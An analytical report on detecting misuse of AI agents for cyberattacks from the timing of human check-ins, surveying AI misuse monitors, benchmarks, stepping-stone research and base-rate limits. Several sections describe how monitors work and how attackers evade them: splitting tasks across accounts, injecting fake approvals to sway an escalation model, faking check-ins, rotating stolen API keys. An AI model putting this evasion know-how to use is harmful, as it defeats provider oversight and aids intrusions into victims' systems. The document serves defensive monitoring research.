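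PwC UK's *Operation Cloud Hopper* makes a similar argument about APT10, a group that had broken into companies that manage other firms' computer systems. The group built its malware, registered its domains and carried out most of its intrusions at times that fit a working day in China. Data Center Knowledge's *Global hacking operation is targeting MSPs, stealing customer data* (2017) adds that the hackers seemed to pause for lunch. PwC and its partner BAE Systems also relied on the group's choice of targets, which closely matched China's strategic interests.

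Time of day would be weak evidence without that context. The Cipher Brief considers an operation that took place during Moscow business hours, from a Russian internet address, by someone with a Cyrillic keyboard. Even together, these clues wouldn't identify the attacker, because they fit any hacker in Russia and anyone elsewhere pretending to be there.

The method also needs many timestamps. *Wave your false flags! Deception tactics muddying attribution in targeted attacks* (Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade, 2016) reviews the evidence investigators use to attribute attacks and how attackers manipulate it. According to Kaspersky's summary of the paper, *Threat actors master false flags tactics to deceive victims and security teams*, investigators can estimate a general time zone if they collect enough related malware samples, but the timestamps in malware files are very easy to alter.

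A provider records check-in times on its own servers, so an attacker can't edit them afterward. However, a few check-ins from one session are very little data. If the times in the sample log were in UTC, its four check-ins would fit a nine-to-five day in five whole-hour time zones, from London in winter to Dubai.

The timestamps may not match the operator's own business hours, either. MITRE's *System Time Discovery* lists ComRAT, malware that reads the victim's clock and performs tasks during the victim's business hours. Honest testers also work at odd times. If a client in Frankfurt permits testing only during German office hours, a tester in California will approve exploits in the middle of the night.

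### From timing to intent

Beacon detectors and reply times can indicate automation, typing rhythm can help identify who is typing, and working hours can suggest a rough time zone. Each can be evidence of misuse only to the extent that attackers and legitimate users differ in that property, so even a perfect detector has a limited likelihood ratio. If 80 percent of attacks and 60 percent of authorized tests were automated, a positive result from a perfect automation detector would have a likelihood ratio of 1.33. Errors that were equally common in both groups would bring the ratio closer to 1.

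Identity can be much stronger evidence if the provider already knows something about the person. A typing rhythm that matched a banned attacker's would be a good reason to investigate, mainly because of what the attacker had done before. Similarly, the time zone was more informative in the APT10 case because investigators also knew whom the group had attacked.

Permission is an agreement between a tester and an owner, and it needn't affect how the tester works. If a tester's contract ends at midnight and the tester carries on, the work at 12:01 is unauthorized, but the same person is still answering the same agent from the same time zone at the same speed.

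## How do current monitors catch long campaigns, and would check-in data help them?

Providers already catch some long campaigns, but none appears to have said that it uses the timing of human approvals to do so. Their monitors differ mainly in how much of a user's activity they cover at once. Check-in data would be worth collecting only if it helped providers catch attackers sooner or catch ones that these monitors miss.

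### From single requests to whole accounts

The narrowest kind of monitor is a classifier that judges one request at a time. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) explain in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* that Anthropic uses such classifiers on its most capable models to block prohibited activity, including ransomware development and mass data theft. Attackers and defenders share many other tasks, and Anthropic sends the riskier ones through its Cyber Verification Program, which lets defensive practitioners continue their work.

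A probe is a small classifier that uses the numbers a model computes internally while processing text, instead of the text. In principle, it can detect a harmful task even when the wording is ordinary. Anthropic has extended its probes to cover high-risk behavior that Guru and colleagues found among banned users.

Some classifiers also consider the earlier conversation. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) describes one such design, Constitutional Classifiers++, in which a lightweight model checks each new message against the conversation so far and passes suspicious cases to a heavier model. But the check covers only one conversation. GTG-1002's framework gave Claude tasks that each looked legitimate, so a monitor of this kind could have allowed them all.

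Account review covers more activity because investigators can study what an account has done over time. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes threat investigators who do this, and Anthropic uses their findings to strengthen its automated safeguards. Investigators can review only a small share of accounts, so they need a way to choose which ones.

Monitors that join evidence across sessions could catch long campaigns, but they need stored data. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that the company can't detect the most sophisticated misuse if it analyzes each interaction separately and then discards it. Anthropic therefore began keeping data for 30 days with its Fable 5 model. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that Anthropic doesn't explain why it chose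 30 days. The attack on nine Mexican government agencies ran from December to February, so a monitor with only 30 days of data couldn't have examined all of it at once unless it had kept summaries of older sessions.

On November 24, Anthropic opened a public beta of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards for business customers that don't let it store their data (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*). The system looks for misuse spread across many requests while the logs stay in the customer's own cloud. The customer's staff handle the alerts, so the system has the same weakness as customers' own logs when the customer is the attacker.

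### What 832 banned accounts reveal about risk

Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's activity to MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques and recorded 13,873 observations. They also gave each account a risk score, called ARiES, from 0 to 100.

The score adds together the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. Traditional risk formulas multiply their factors, so a zero for any factor makes the total zero. Guru and colleagues chose addition so that incomplete evidence would still count. For example, an attacker who has built working malware but has no known victims still gets a substantial score. The score measures how concerning a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

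The number of techniques an actor used correlated only weakly with this score, at 0.27, so a linear fit on technique count would explain about 7 percent of the variation in risk. Technical skill had a similar correlation of 0.28 after the researchers removed skill from the score to avoid circularity. One likely reason is that using many techniques has become common. The median actor used 16, which Guru and colleagues say might have indicated a well-resourced operation five years earlier.

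GTG-1002 used 30 techniques and scored 100, the maximum. Dozens of medium-risk actors had comparable profiles, and several low-risk actors used more than 30 techniques. Guru and colleagues attribute GTG-1002's score to the way it linked techniques into one operation that Claude carried out largely by itself. That may be right, but the score can't isolate the effect of autonomy. A state-sponsored group that broke into government systems would rate highly for threat profile and impact even if its operators had typed every command.

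The kind of technique mattered more than the number of techniques. The 54 actors who used a model for lateral movement (spreading from one machine to others inside a network) had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 overall. GTG-1002's operators gave one of their approvals around this stage, when they authorized the use of stolen credentials on further machines. That approval might add little to a monitor that already detects lateral movement.

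Every account in the study was banned, so the results show how attackers differ from one another but not how they differ from legitimate users. Technique count could still help tell attackers from legitimate users, because an ordinary programmer's agent would probably use few of MITRE's techniques. An authorized tester's agent, however, might use dozens.

Anthropic plans to develop detection signals for behavior that MITRE's catalogue doesn't cover well, including "multistep autonomous execution" and a model's own decisions to change direction during an attack. A measure of autonomous execution could include how long an agent works between check-ins. Guru and colleagues don't say whether Anthropic's measure will include this, and they don't mention approval timing.

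### Joining weak evidence across accounts

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor for attackers who divide a harmful task among many accounts. "Stateful" means that the monitor remembers earlier requests, and "online" means that it works while requests arrive. It handles each request in four steps:

1. **Suspicion score.** An ordinary monitor reads the request and its conversation, then gives it a score from 0 to 1.
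2. **Embedding.** Another model turns the text into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. **Clustering.** The system compares the embedding with the center of each existing group of requests. The request joins the closest group, or starts a new one if none is close enough.
4. **Escalation.** If the request is very suspicious, or its group has accumulated enough suspicious material, a language model reads the most suspicious items together and decides whether to refuse the request.

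Suppose the system escalates a request if it scores at least 0.8, or if the five highest scores in its group add up to at least 2.5. (These thresholds are invented.) If five accounts each send a related request that scores 0.55, no single request reaches 0.8. But the five scores add up to 2.75, so the system would escalate the fifth request.

The third step keeps the system fast because there are far fewer groups than transcripts, and comparing a new request with every stored transcript would take too long. Only a small fraction of requests reach the slower language model, so about 99 percent of traffic has almost no added delay.

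Brown and colleagues tested the monitor with an adapted version of ARTEMIS, the penetration-testing system that Lin and colleagues had run on a university network. In the adapted version, one model supervises other agents and gives each a narrow task that resembles ordinary engineering. A standard monitor caught nearly every attack split up within a single conversation, but only about 20 percent of those spread across accounts.

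They then mixed the distributed attacks into harmless traffic from coding agents and web chats, with 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. They counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused any harmful request in it.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
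| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Stateful | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The stateful monitor also caught attacks about 30 percent earlier, measured in harmful steps rather than hours. With 100 times as much harmless traffic, the 99th-percentile detection delay fell from 37.2 steps to 25.4. Part of this improvement comes from catching more campaigns, because the researchers counted each missed campaign's full length as its delay.

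Brown and colleagues report that the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows. The table doesn't isolate this effect, because the rows for different amounts of traffic also have different false-positive rates. But the trend matters for a large provider, whose traffic may well contain far less than one harmful conversation per hundred.

The test also doesn't establish whether the monitor can distinguish authorized security work from misuse. Its rules treated exploitation exercises as prohibited, and its harmless traffic was mostly coding and web tasks. The 1.47 percent false-positive rate on that traffic is therefore weak evidence of how often the monitor would stop an authorized penetration test. The instructions include a warning that the policy can block legitimate defensive work.

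Six people then spent two months attacking the monitor with full access to its scores and groupings. They produced more than 100,000 attacks and found two weaknesses. The monitor could split one campaign among neighboring groups, and it could keep ambiguous examples in memory for too long, which caused false alarms. The researchers used these findings to improve the design.

In one kind of attack, the testers added fake approvals and fake classifier results to influence the language model in the fourth step. The monitor caught 82 percent of these sessions. A system that used check-ins would need to take them from trusted event records, because an approval that appears only in the conversation text may be fake.

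### Counting what a user has obtained

Isak and Dressman's detector, Magnet, keeps a record of what each user has obtained from a model over many sessions. Experts first list the components that a kind of attack requires. After each session, a language model reads the assistant's outputs and identifies which components they contain. Magnet adds these components to the user's record and never removes any. It flags the user once the record contains a large enough share of the components for one attack.

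Harmless sessions don't erase Magnet's earlier marks, so it is hard to hide an attack among them. If an attack required eight components and the threshold were half, Magnet would flag a user who obtained four of them over four sessions, however many other sessions came in between.

Isak and Dressman tested three detectors on 336 scenarios covering phishing and the making of an incendiary device. They compared the detectors by F1, which combines the detection rate with precision (the share of flagged cases that are malicious). A detector that analyzed each session separately had a precision of 96.2 percent but caught 44.6 percent of attacks, for an F1 of 61.0 percent. One that kept the 20 most suspicious messages from a user's history caught 72.0 percent, for an F1 of 81.8 percent. The third, Magnet, caught 75.0 percent, for an F1 of 84.0 percent.

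Most of the improvement therefore came simply from looking across sessions. Magnet beat the 20-message method by only 2.2 points, though it was more reliable when the researchers flooded the history with repeated messages. With 25 copies, the 20-message method's detection rate fell from 59 to 43 percent, while Magnet's stayed between 62 and 73 percent throughout the test.

Those figures imply that Magnet's precision was about 95 percent. If half the scenarios were malicious, it flagged roughly 3.6 percent of the harmless ones. The test assumed that each attacker used one account and didn't adapt to the detector, but GTG-1002 used several.

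Magnet ignores the user's messages by design. Isak and Dressman argue that users can easily disguise their intentions in a prompt, while the model's outputs show what those users have gained. This argument applies to what people write in check-ins, such as a claim that a client has approved the next phase. It applies less directly to when they check in, but Magnet doesn't use that timing either.

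### When more history makes detection worse

A monitor that reads the full log can still miss an attack. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) compared three ways of giving a user's history to the same language model. The model either judged each session separately, read the full log, or read up to 50 messages that departed most from the agent's permitted work.

Two test sets each contained 26 attacks and 28 harmless scenarios. Half of the harmless scenarios in each set were designed to resemble attacks. In the second set, another model had reworded suspicious attack sessions so that each looked more innocent on its own.

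| What the model read | Original attacks caught | Reworded attacks caught | Easy harmless cases flagged | Difficult harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One session at a time | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Full log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Up to 50 selected messages | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

The model missed attacks even though it had the full logs, which took up less than 15 percent of the text it could accept. Azarafrooz attributes this to dilution by harmless messages. Adding every click and timestamp to a monitor's input could make the dilution worse, so a provider would probably do better to calculate a few check-in features and add those instead.

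The sample is too small to rank the methods confidently. A standard 95 percent confidence interval is 54 to 86 percent for 19 of 26, and 32 to 68 percent for 13 of 26. All the attacks were also synthetic, and every detector used a Claude model.

One type of difficult harmless case, which Azarafrooz calls "approval fatigue," resembles a check-in pattern. A long series of routine approvals is followed in the last session by a request to approve one more thing. The difficult cases consisted of this pattern and one other, and the full-log monitor wrongly flagged half of them. Approvals therefore appear in this benchmark as a source of false alarms, not as evidence of an attack.

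### Whether the alarm comes at the right moment

In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) measured when monitors first raised an alarm, because catching a data thief is of limited use once the data is gone. They created about 6,200 agent transcripts and marked a "harm window" in the harmful ones. This window runs from when the agent first commits to a harmful action until it carries out the overall goal.

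In one example, an agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25 and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. An alarm at message 30 would count as timely. An alarm at message 1 would be too early, because the agent had not yet done anything harmful, and one at message 71 would be too late.

Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor configurations, each with a false-positive rate of up to 10 percent. Most caught 78 to 96 percent of attacks in which a user split a harmful goal into smaller requests. But their first alarm fell inside the harm window in only 14 to 50 percent of these attacks, mostly because they raised it too early. For a provider, an early alarm is better than a late one, but it may mean the monitor reacted to suspicious wording before there was much evidence.

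The benchmark also includes attacks in which malicious instructions reach the agent through a tool, for example in an email it reads. Monitors that judged the agent's actions did well on both kinds of attack. A monitor that judged the intent of the requested tasks was excellent at detecting divided requests but little better than chance at detecting the malicious instructions. This suggests that any check-in feature should supplement a monitor of the agent's actions rather than replace it.

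### Has anyone tested check-ins?

No published study appears to have tested the timing or frequency of human approvals as a way to detect misuse. None of the detectors in the four monitoring papers takes check-in timing as an input, and most of the papers' attack data couldn't support such a test because no person decided when to reply.

| Work | What the detector receives | Who sends the attacker's messages | How the work treats time |
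|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | Suspicion scores, session labels and text | A supervising model | Attacker turns before detection |
| Isak and Dressman | The assistant's outputs | A model playing the attacker | No timing measure |
| Azarafrooz | Messages from users | A model that wrote each session from a plan | Order of messages |
| Pramod and colleagues | Part or all of a transcript | A script of requests | Position of the first alarm |

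People did attack Brown and colleagues' monitor in the two-month exercise, but the published analysis doesn't examine when they sent their messages.

The closest proposal, from *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026), is that organizations track how often an agent takes a high-impact action without a recorded approval, and how soon someone cancels or reverses an action. Frequent quick reversals could mean an automated system is malfunctioning or an attacker is exploiting it. The paper doesn't test either measure as a misuse detector, and both are meant for organizations monitoring their own systems.

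*Signals in the Noise* (2026) reports interviews with investigators who use public information to look for AI agents. They considered one account's 56 hours of continuous activity on a code-sharing site a clear sign that the account wasn't human. A provider usually doesn't need such evidence, since it already knows that an agent is running.

### What check-ins would have to add

A check-in pattern that is much more common in attacks can still add nothing to what a good monitor already detects. For example, human approval before exploitation may be rare in ordinary work only because coding seldom involves exploitation, while authorized testers may give that approval as often as attackers do. In that case, the approval would not help a monitor that already detects exploitation.

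Check-in data might help monitors connect accounts supervised by the same person. If three accounts run similar reconnaissance and never receive human replies at the same time, only in turn, one person might be supervising all three. Brown and colleagues' system groups requests by meaning, so it could miss this connection if the tasks looked different. The pattern would still need testing, because three employees on different shifts could also produce it.

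### The missing experiment

The most direct test would compare two monitors that receive the same messages, tool calls and links between sessions. One would also receive the number of check-ins per hour of agent work, the gaps between them, the reply delays and how closely the check-ins followed changes of phase. Since both monitors could read what people wrote, any difference in their results would come from the check-in pattern.

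Researchers would need malicious runs and authorized penetration tests matched by product, model, length, type of target and phases reached. They should report results both with and without matching on approval settings, because without it the monitor might only learn that one group used auto-approve more often, but matching might also remove a real difference between the groups.

Both groups would need reliable labels. Labeling a test as authorized would require confirming permission with the target's owner. For malicious runs, a provider could use campaigns its investigators have already confirmed. Guru and colleagues found that 80 percent of the banned accounts in their study had misused Claude Code. Anthropic can observe more check-ins in Claude Code than in its other products, so some of the necessary records may have existed.

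Confirmed campaigns are a biased sample, though. If the existing monitor found most of them, its detection rate will look excellent, leaving little room for check-in data to improve it. The test should therefore include attacks discovered in other ways, such as through victims or evidence on an attacker's server. Researchers could also hire security teams to run authorized tests and simulated intrusions on a practice network. That would provide complete logs, but hired intruders, who risk nothing, may supervise an agent differently from real attackers.

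The researchers should train both monitors on earlier runs, set their alarm thresholds on separate data, and then test them on later runs by operators who appear in neither dataset. Testing on later runs matters because attackers' behavior changes quickly. In Guru and colleagues' study, the share of accounts with medium risk or higher rose from 33 to 56 percent between the two halves of the year. If the same operators appeared in training and testing, a monitor could succeed by recognizing one person's habits.

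Setting the threshold on the test data would make the results look better than they are. When Pramod and colleagues set thresholds on separate data, the share of divided attacks that one model flagged inside the harm window fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

The main result would be each monitor's detection rate at the same low false-positive rate, such as 1 percent of authorized tests. With 1,000 authorized tests, a 1 percent rate would mean about ten false alarms, and the actual false-positive rate could plausibly be between 0.5 and 1.8 percent. The researchers should also report how many attacks each monitor caught before exploitation began, since GTG-1002's approvals came fairly late.

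Finding enough attacks is harder. Suppose that, of all malicious campaigns, 15 percent were caught only by the monitor with check-ins and 5 percent only by the one without them. Researchers would need about 155 malicious campaigns to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this ten-point improvement at the usual 5 percent significance level. Guru and colleagues found only 54 accounts that had used a model for lateral movement in a year, and some of them may have belonged to the same campaign. Several providers might have to pool their cases.

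The researchers could also swap the check-in times between matched authorized and malicious runs, then retrain and retest the second monitor. If it performed just as well with the swapped times, the timing of check-ins couldn't explain its advantage.

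## Could attackers change their check-in pattern?

Attackers who knew that a provider was monitoring check-ins could easily change most of the pattern, since typing a few extra messages takes a minute. Other parts of an attack are harder to change, because the attacker would have to work more slowly or steal less.

### What each feature costs to change

The ranking below lists ways attackers could change their check-in pattern, from easiest to hardest. It is a judgment based on the known cases, since nobody appears to have measured how hard each one is.

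| Feature | What the attacker gives up by changing it | Part of the check-in pattern? |
|---|---|---|
| Number of messages | Seconds of typing, or nothing if software sends them | Yes |
| Spacing and reply delays | Some waiting time | Yes |
| Wording | A few minutes, or a little model use | Yes |
| Approvals at changes of phase | Some work on the software around the agent | Yes |
| Real human review of results | Skilled attention if there is more of it, accuracy if there is less | Partly, because the provider receives only the reply |
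| Speed | Time in which the victim may notice | No |
| Number of victims attacked at once | Stolen data and income | No |
| Actions on the target | The attack itself | No |

The four features that are easiest for attackers to change are all part of the check-in pattern. They include human approvals between phases of an attack, which attackers can keep out of the model's logs by using their own framework.

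The three features that attackers would lose the most by changing concern what the agent does, and a monitor of tool calls can already track them. Anthropic reports breaches that took two to three hours and individual operators who handled dozens of victims in parallel. An attacker who gave up that speed and scale to resemble a careful tester would lose much of the benefit of using an agent.

The less reliable the models are, the more mistakes attackers risk by cutting back on human review. GTG-1002's operators had to check Claude's findings because some were false. In spring 2026, an attacker whom Anthropic tracks as GTG-50029 gave part of this checking to subagents, which vetted findings from different AI models. If such checks work well, an attacker can review less without making more mistakes.

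### Why a known threshold loses value

Suppose a rule flags sessions with less than one check-in per two hours of agent work. In this invented example, it catches 60 percent of attacks and flags 5 percent of legitimate sessions, for a likelihood ratio of 12. The provider then publishes the threshold, and four out of five attackers whom the rule would have caught send enough extra messages to pass. Legitimate users have no reason to change, so the rule still flags 5 percent of their sessions. It now catches 12 percent of attacks, and the likelihood ratio drops to 2.4.

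Keeping the threshold secret would slow attackers' efforts to adapt. GTG-20006 could test its malware against security products until they missed it, but an attacker has no copy of a provider's monitor to test against. They would have to risk accounts and see which ones the provider banned. They would learn little about any single threshold from a ban, since the provider may have acted on other evidence. However, stolen or resold access makes lost accounts cheaper to replace.

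Some attackers wouldn't bother to adapt. According to Anthropic, one suspected affiliate of the ShinyHunters group exposed the address of their own server and several access tokens. A simple rule might still catch people this careless after others had learned to avoid it.

### What stepping-stone research found

Network security researchers have studied a similar contest for decades. Intruders often log in through a chain of hacked computers, called stepping stones, so that the victim sees only the last one. Encryption hides the commands, but the timing of the intruder's keystrokes still passes along the chain.

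*Detecting Stepping Stones* (Zhang and Paxson, 2000) describes a program that looked for pairs of connections that often fell silent and then resumed at nearly the same time. The program treated a connection as idle after half a second without data. It flagged a pair if the two connections resumed within 80 milliseconds of each other often enough, including several times in a row. In one day's traffic at a national laboratory, it found 21 of 23 stepping-stone pairs among 3,831 connections and raised no false alarms. The two it missed lasted 15 and 34 seconds.

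Zhang and Paxson acknowledged that an intruder could evade detection by adding a lag of more than 80 milliseconds, which a person would hardly notice. A wider timing window would make evasion more annoying for the intruder, but it would also match unrelated connections. In one set of tests on traffic from the University of California at Berkeley, false pairs rose from 0 at 80 milliseconds to 12 at 120 and 28 at 160. A provider that loosened a check-in rule to catch attackers who had adapted would face a similar trade-off.

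Donoho and colleagues (2002) assumed that an intruder will tolerate only so much delay. *Tracing the Chain* (Mathews, Wright and Hopper, 2026) explains that Donoho's team used wavelets to separate short-term from long-term timing patterns. A delay of up to two seconds, for example, can scramble the gaps between keystrokes but can't hide that both connections were busy at 9:00, quiet at 9:10 and busy again at 9:30. If the delay has a limit, a long enough connection will therefore tend to reveal the link.

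Later methods also relied on such limits. *A signal processing perspective to stepping-stone detection* assumes a limit on the attacker's delay or memory. Peng, Ning and colleagues (2005) used watermarks, small timing changes that the defender adds to one connection and looks for in another. Their method could link connections even when the attacker added limited delays and chaff, which is meaningless traffic used as a disguise.

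In independent tests reported in *Evading stepping-stone detection with enough chaff*, Clausen, Gibson and Aspinall compared eight methods on the same simulated attacks. They set the detection thresholds to give a false-positive rate of 0.4 percent and added random delays of up to 1.5 seconds. The delays made several methods useless, although two that look for signs of disguise caught the larger delays fairly reliably. With suitable chaff (dummy packets), none of the eight was reliable, contradicting researchers' claims that several of them were robust.

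The detector that Mathews and colleagues tested in 2026 found over 99 percent of linked connections in ordinary protocols, with a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent. It also handled padding well. But even modest timing changes made it much less accurate, so this simple disguise still works after a quarter of a century of research.

### Which assumptions apply to agent approvals

The assumption that attackers can tolerate only short delays mostly fails when they use agents. A person typing commands waits for each response, so even a short lag soon becomes a nuisance, but someone whose agent works for hours has much less reason to hurry. If GTG-1002's operators had waited an extra hour before each of their four to six decisions, they would have added four to six hours to an operation whose sessions lasted several days. Delay matters more in a fast attack, such as one ShinyHunters affiliate's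 three-hour takeover of a cloud environment, which an extra hour would have lengthened by a third.

Each campaign also has too few approvals for stepping-stone detection methods. The methods that Clausen and colleagues compared need 300 to 1,500 packets to detect a stepping stone. At five approvals per campaign, a provider would need 60 campaigns to collect even 300 events. Long-term patterns can survive a bounded delay only if there is enough activity to form them.

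Stepping-stone detectors also compare two records of the same activity, but a provider judging a single session has only one. The methods are better suited to finding accounts that the same person supervises. In principle, a provider could slightly delay one account's results and see whether check-ins on another account also shifted in time. This would need many check-ins and would slow down honest customers.

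Check-in patterns are also vulnerable to chaff, since an attacker can add meaningless check-ins to a session. Intent is as hard to judge from check-ins as it is from stepping stones. Zhang and Paxson found more than 100 stepping stones a day at Berkeley, virtually all of them legitimate, although they had expected that a stepping stone would usually lead them to an intruder. One user, for example, regularly logged in to a computer in Asia and from there back to Berkeley.

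Attackers can delay or hide their approvals, but an agent still has to obtain a password before using it, just as a relay has to receive a command before forwarding it. However, the evidence of this order is in the agent's tool calls, which a provider can read without knowing when anyone checked in.

### Would fake check-ins use up an attacker's time?

Defenders can reasonably reply that if attackers have to imitate close supervision, they will spend more time on each victim and attack fewer of them. Even a monitor that attackers can evade would then reduce the harm.

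Forcing attackers to check in more often limits how many runs they can manage, provided they really review the work. In the exploitation example that Anthropic published from the GTG-1002 campaign, the midpoints of the ranges are 150 minutes of work for Claude and six for the operator. Each run therefore needs six minutes of the operator's time out of every 156, so one operator with a perfect timetable could keep 26 runs going. If a monitor made the operator spend six minutes reviewing Claude's work after every 30 minutes of it, each run would need six minutes out of every 36, and the operator could manage only six runs.

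Fake check-ins take almost none of the operator's time. The operator could keep the one real review and type "continue" at the other four stops. At five seconds each, these replies would add 20 seconds per run, and the operator could still manage about 25 runs. If software sent the replies, the number would stay at 26. These figures are illustrative, but the result doesn't depend much on them, because sending a message takes much less time than reading the results.

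A provider could give more weight to replies that respond to the agent's findings, such as a correction that mentions a particular machine. But an attacker could have a second model read the findings and write these replies. The attacker would pay for the extra model use, or the victim would if the attacker were using stolen access.

Fake check-ins could also give an attacker away. Zhang and Paxson noted that once defenders know a particular disguise, it can become easy to recognize. For example, a long series of replies that never affect the agent's work might look suspicious. But honest users also approve most permission prompts without changing the agent's plans. To make attackers spend real time, a provider would need a check that software can't pass for them, and software can fake both the number of replies and their timing.

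### Stolen keys and the rightful customer's habits

Some attackers hide behind another customer's identity, so they have less need to disguise their own habits. GTG-50029, a French-speaking political activist, attacked European political parties, media outlets and think tanks, as well as the software companies that serve them. Anthropic counted 42 targets and found that the attacker gained internal access to at least 14. The campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the secret codes that identify a customer's programs to a provider. The attacker's software rotated among the keys, so its requests blended in with those of the rightful owners.

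Anthropic says that attackers can sell stolen keys, use them to get computing power at someone else's expense, and conceal their own activity. This concealment makes misuse harder to detect for any monitor that compares customers with their own past behavior. An attacker's 500 requests a day would double the traffic of an owner who normally sends 500, but add only 0.5 percent to that of an owner who sends 100,000. Attackers can make each increase smaller by dividing the work among several owners' keys.

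Attacks made with a stolen key can also change the customer's baseline. One key stolen by suspected ShinyHunters affiliates remained in use for attacks for roughly three weeks. If a provider compared each day with the customer's average over the previous 30 days, and an attacker used a key every day for 21 days, 70 percent of the days in that average would include attack traffic. After 30 days, all of them would. The monitor would then treat the attack as normal and might raise an alarm when it stopped.

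An older, fixed baseline would avoid this problem, but honest users' behavior changes too quickly for it to stay accurate. Stolen keys could also spoil the research that a provider would need to do first. If researchers assumed that every established customer was honest, some check-ins by attackers using stolen keys would end up in the legitimate comparison group.

A sudden change in a customer's habits might still expose the theft, especially at the start. Suppose a shop uses its API key for a chatbot that answers questions about deliveries. If someone suddenly began using the key to direct network scans for hours at night, with no human replies, the provider would have good reason to investigate. The missing replies would add little to the evidence from the scans, because a provider can't reliably join API requests into sessions, and some customers start running unattended agents for legitimate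 reasons.

When an attacker uses a stolen key, the provider can ask the rightful customer whether the scans are theirs, and the customer can cancel the key if they aren't. The provider has no such customer to ask when attackers use their own accounts. If the attacker has other keys, though, canceling one may only interrupt the campaign. Switching keys, as GTG-50020 did, also leaves the record of earlier check-ins with the old account.

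### Open models and resold access

Attackers can avoid a provider's monitoring altogether by downloading an open-weight model and running it on their own hardware. A 2026 Lawfare commentary cites an independent evaluation of Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model released that January. The model was competitive with leading closed models on structured cybersecurity tasks but worse at discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities. An attacker who switched to it would therefore have lost some ability, but open models have kept improving.

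Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* warns that more sophisticated attackers may choose open models or other providers to avoid Anthropic's monitoring. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) says the agency attributed attackers' lower costs largely to widely available hacking frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

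When access is resold, the provider still receives the requests but may mistake many buyers for one customer. Twenty buyers who each check in every two hours would look like one person who checks in every six minutes on average, so an attacker among them would appear closely involved without sending extra messages. Anthropic says that fraudulent resellers also keep replacing used-up keys with newly stolen ones, which could scatter one buyer's check-ins across several customers' records.

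Someone who buys model access from a third party may not know which company logs their requests. GTG-50021, a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, sold what it called discounted access to Claude. It secretly sent customers' requests to a different model and stole their Anthropic login details.

Because of these gaps, a provider's detection rate overstates the share of all malicious campaigns that its monitor catches. If a check-in monitor catches 60 percent of the malicious campaigns in a provider's logs, but half of all such campaigns run elsewhere, it catches only 30 percent of the total. If the monitor drives more attackers away, that share will fall even if the provider's detection rate stays at 60 percent. Driving them away may still be worthwhile if they end up with a weaker model or a reseller that steals from them.

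Organizations under attack can still detect scans and break-in attempts, whichever model directs them. Martin reports that the NCSC says current attack frameworks are noisy and therefore easy to detect, but warns that this could change if future frameworks prioritize stealth.

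## How many legitimate users would be flagged, and what should happen to them?

Attacks are rare among the runs a provider sees, so a monitor can catch most of them and still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. Judging an alarm only by the monitor's accuracy, without considering how rare attacks are, is called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (1999) applied this point to software that looks for break-ins on computer systems in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, and concluded that, under reasonable assumptions, the false-alarm rate is what limits how useful such software can be.

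Axelsson assumed a million audit records a day, one or two intrusions, ten records per intrusion and a single security officer, according to course slides from UBC (2012). With two intrusions, 20 of the million records belong to an attack. If a detector catches all 20 and wrongly flags one harmless record in 1,000, the officer gets about 1,000 false alarms a day along with the 20 true ones. Even at one in 100,000, a third of the alarms would be false. Axelsson warned that the false-alarm rate a system needs may sometimes be unattainable.

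The same arithmetic applies to check-ins. In the earlier invented example, a rule that flags runs with five or fewer check-ins catches 61.6 percent of attacks and flags 6.7 percent of legitimate runs. If 100 of a million runs are malicious, the rule flags about 62 attacks and 67,000 legitimate runs, or roughly 1,090 false alarms for each true one. A flag makes misuse about nine times as likely, but only raises the chance from one in 10,000 to about one in 1,090.

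For half the flags to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.006 percent, or one legitimate run in 16,000. Providers haven't published the base rate of attacks among long agent runs. If it were ten times higher than assumed here, the rule would still raise about 109 false alarms for each attack.

If a person spent 15 minutes reviewing each flag, the million runs would take almost 17,000 hours. Each reviewer would see an attack about once every seven working weeks. Reviewers would probably start to approve cases out of habit, much as Claude Code users do with permission prompts.

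### Narrowing the rule to intrusion activity

A provider could apply the rule only to runs in which another detector has already found scanning, exploitation or password theft. Suppose the detector picks out 90 of the 100 malicious runs and 1,000 legitimate runs, all of which are authorized tests. Malicious runs then make up 8.3 percent of the runs the rule checks, up from 0.01 percent. But the testers in the invented example average only 6 check-ins per run, so the rule flags 44.6 percent of their runs.

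| | All runs | Runs with intrusion activity |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious runs | 100 | 90 |
| Legitimate runs | 999,900 | 1,000 |
| Attacks the rule flags | 62 | 55 |
| Legitimate runs the rule flags | 67,000 | 446 |
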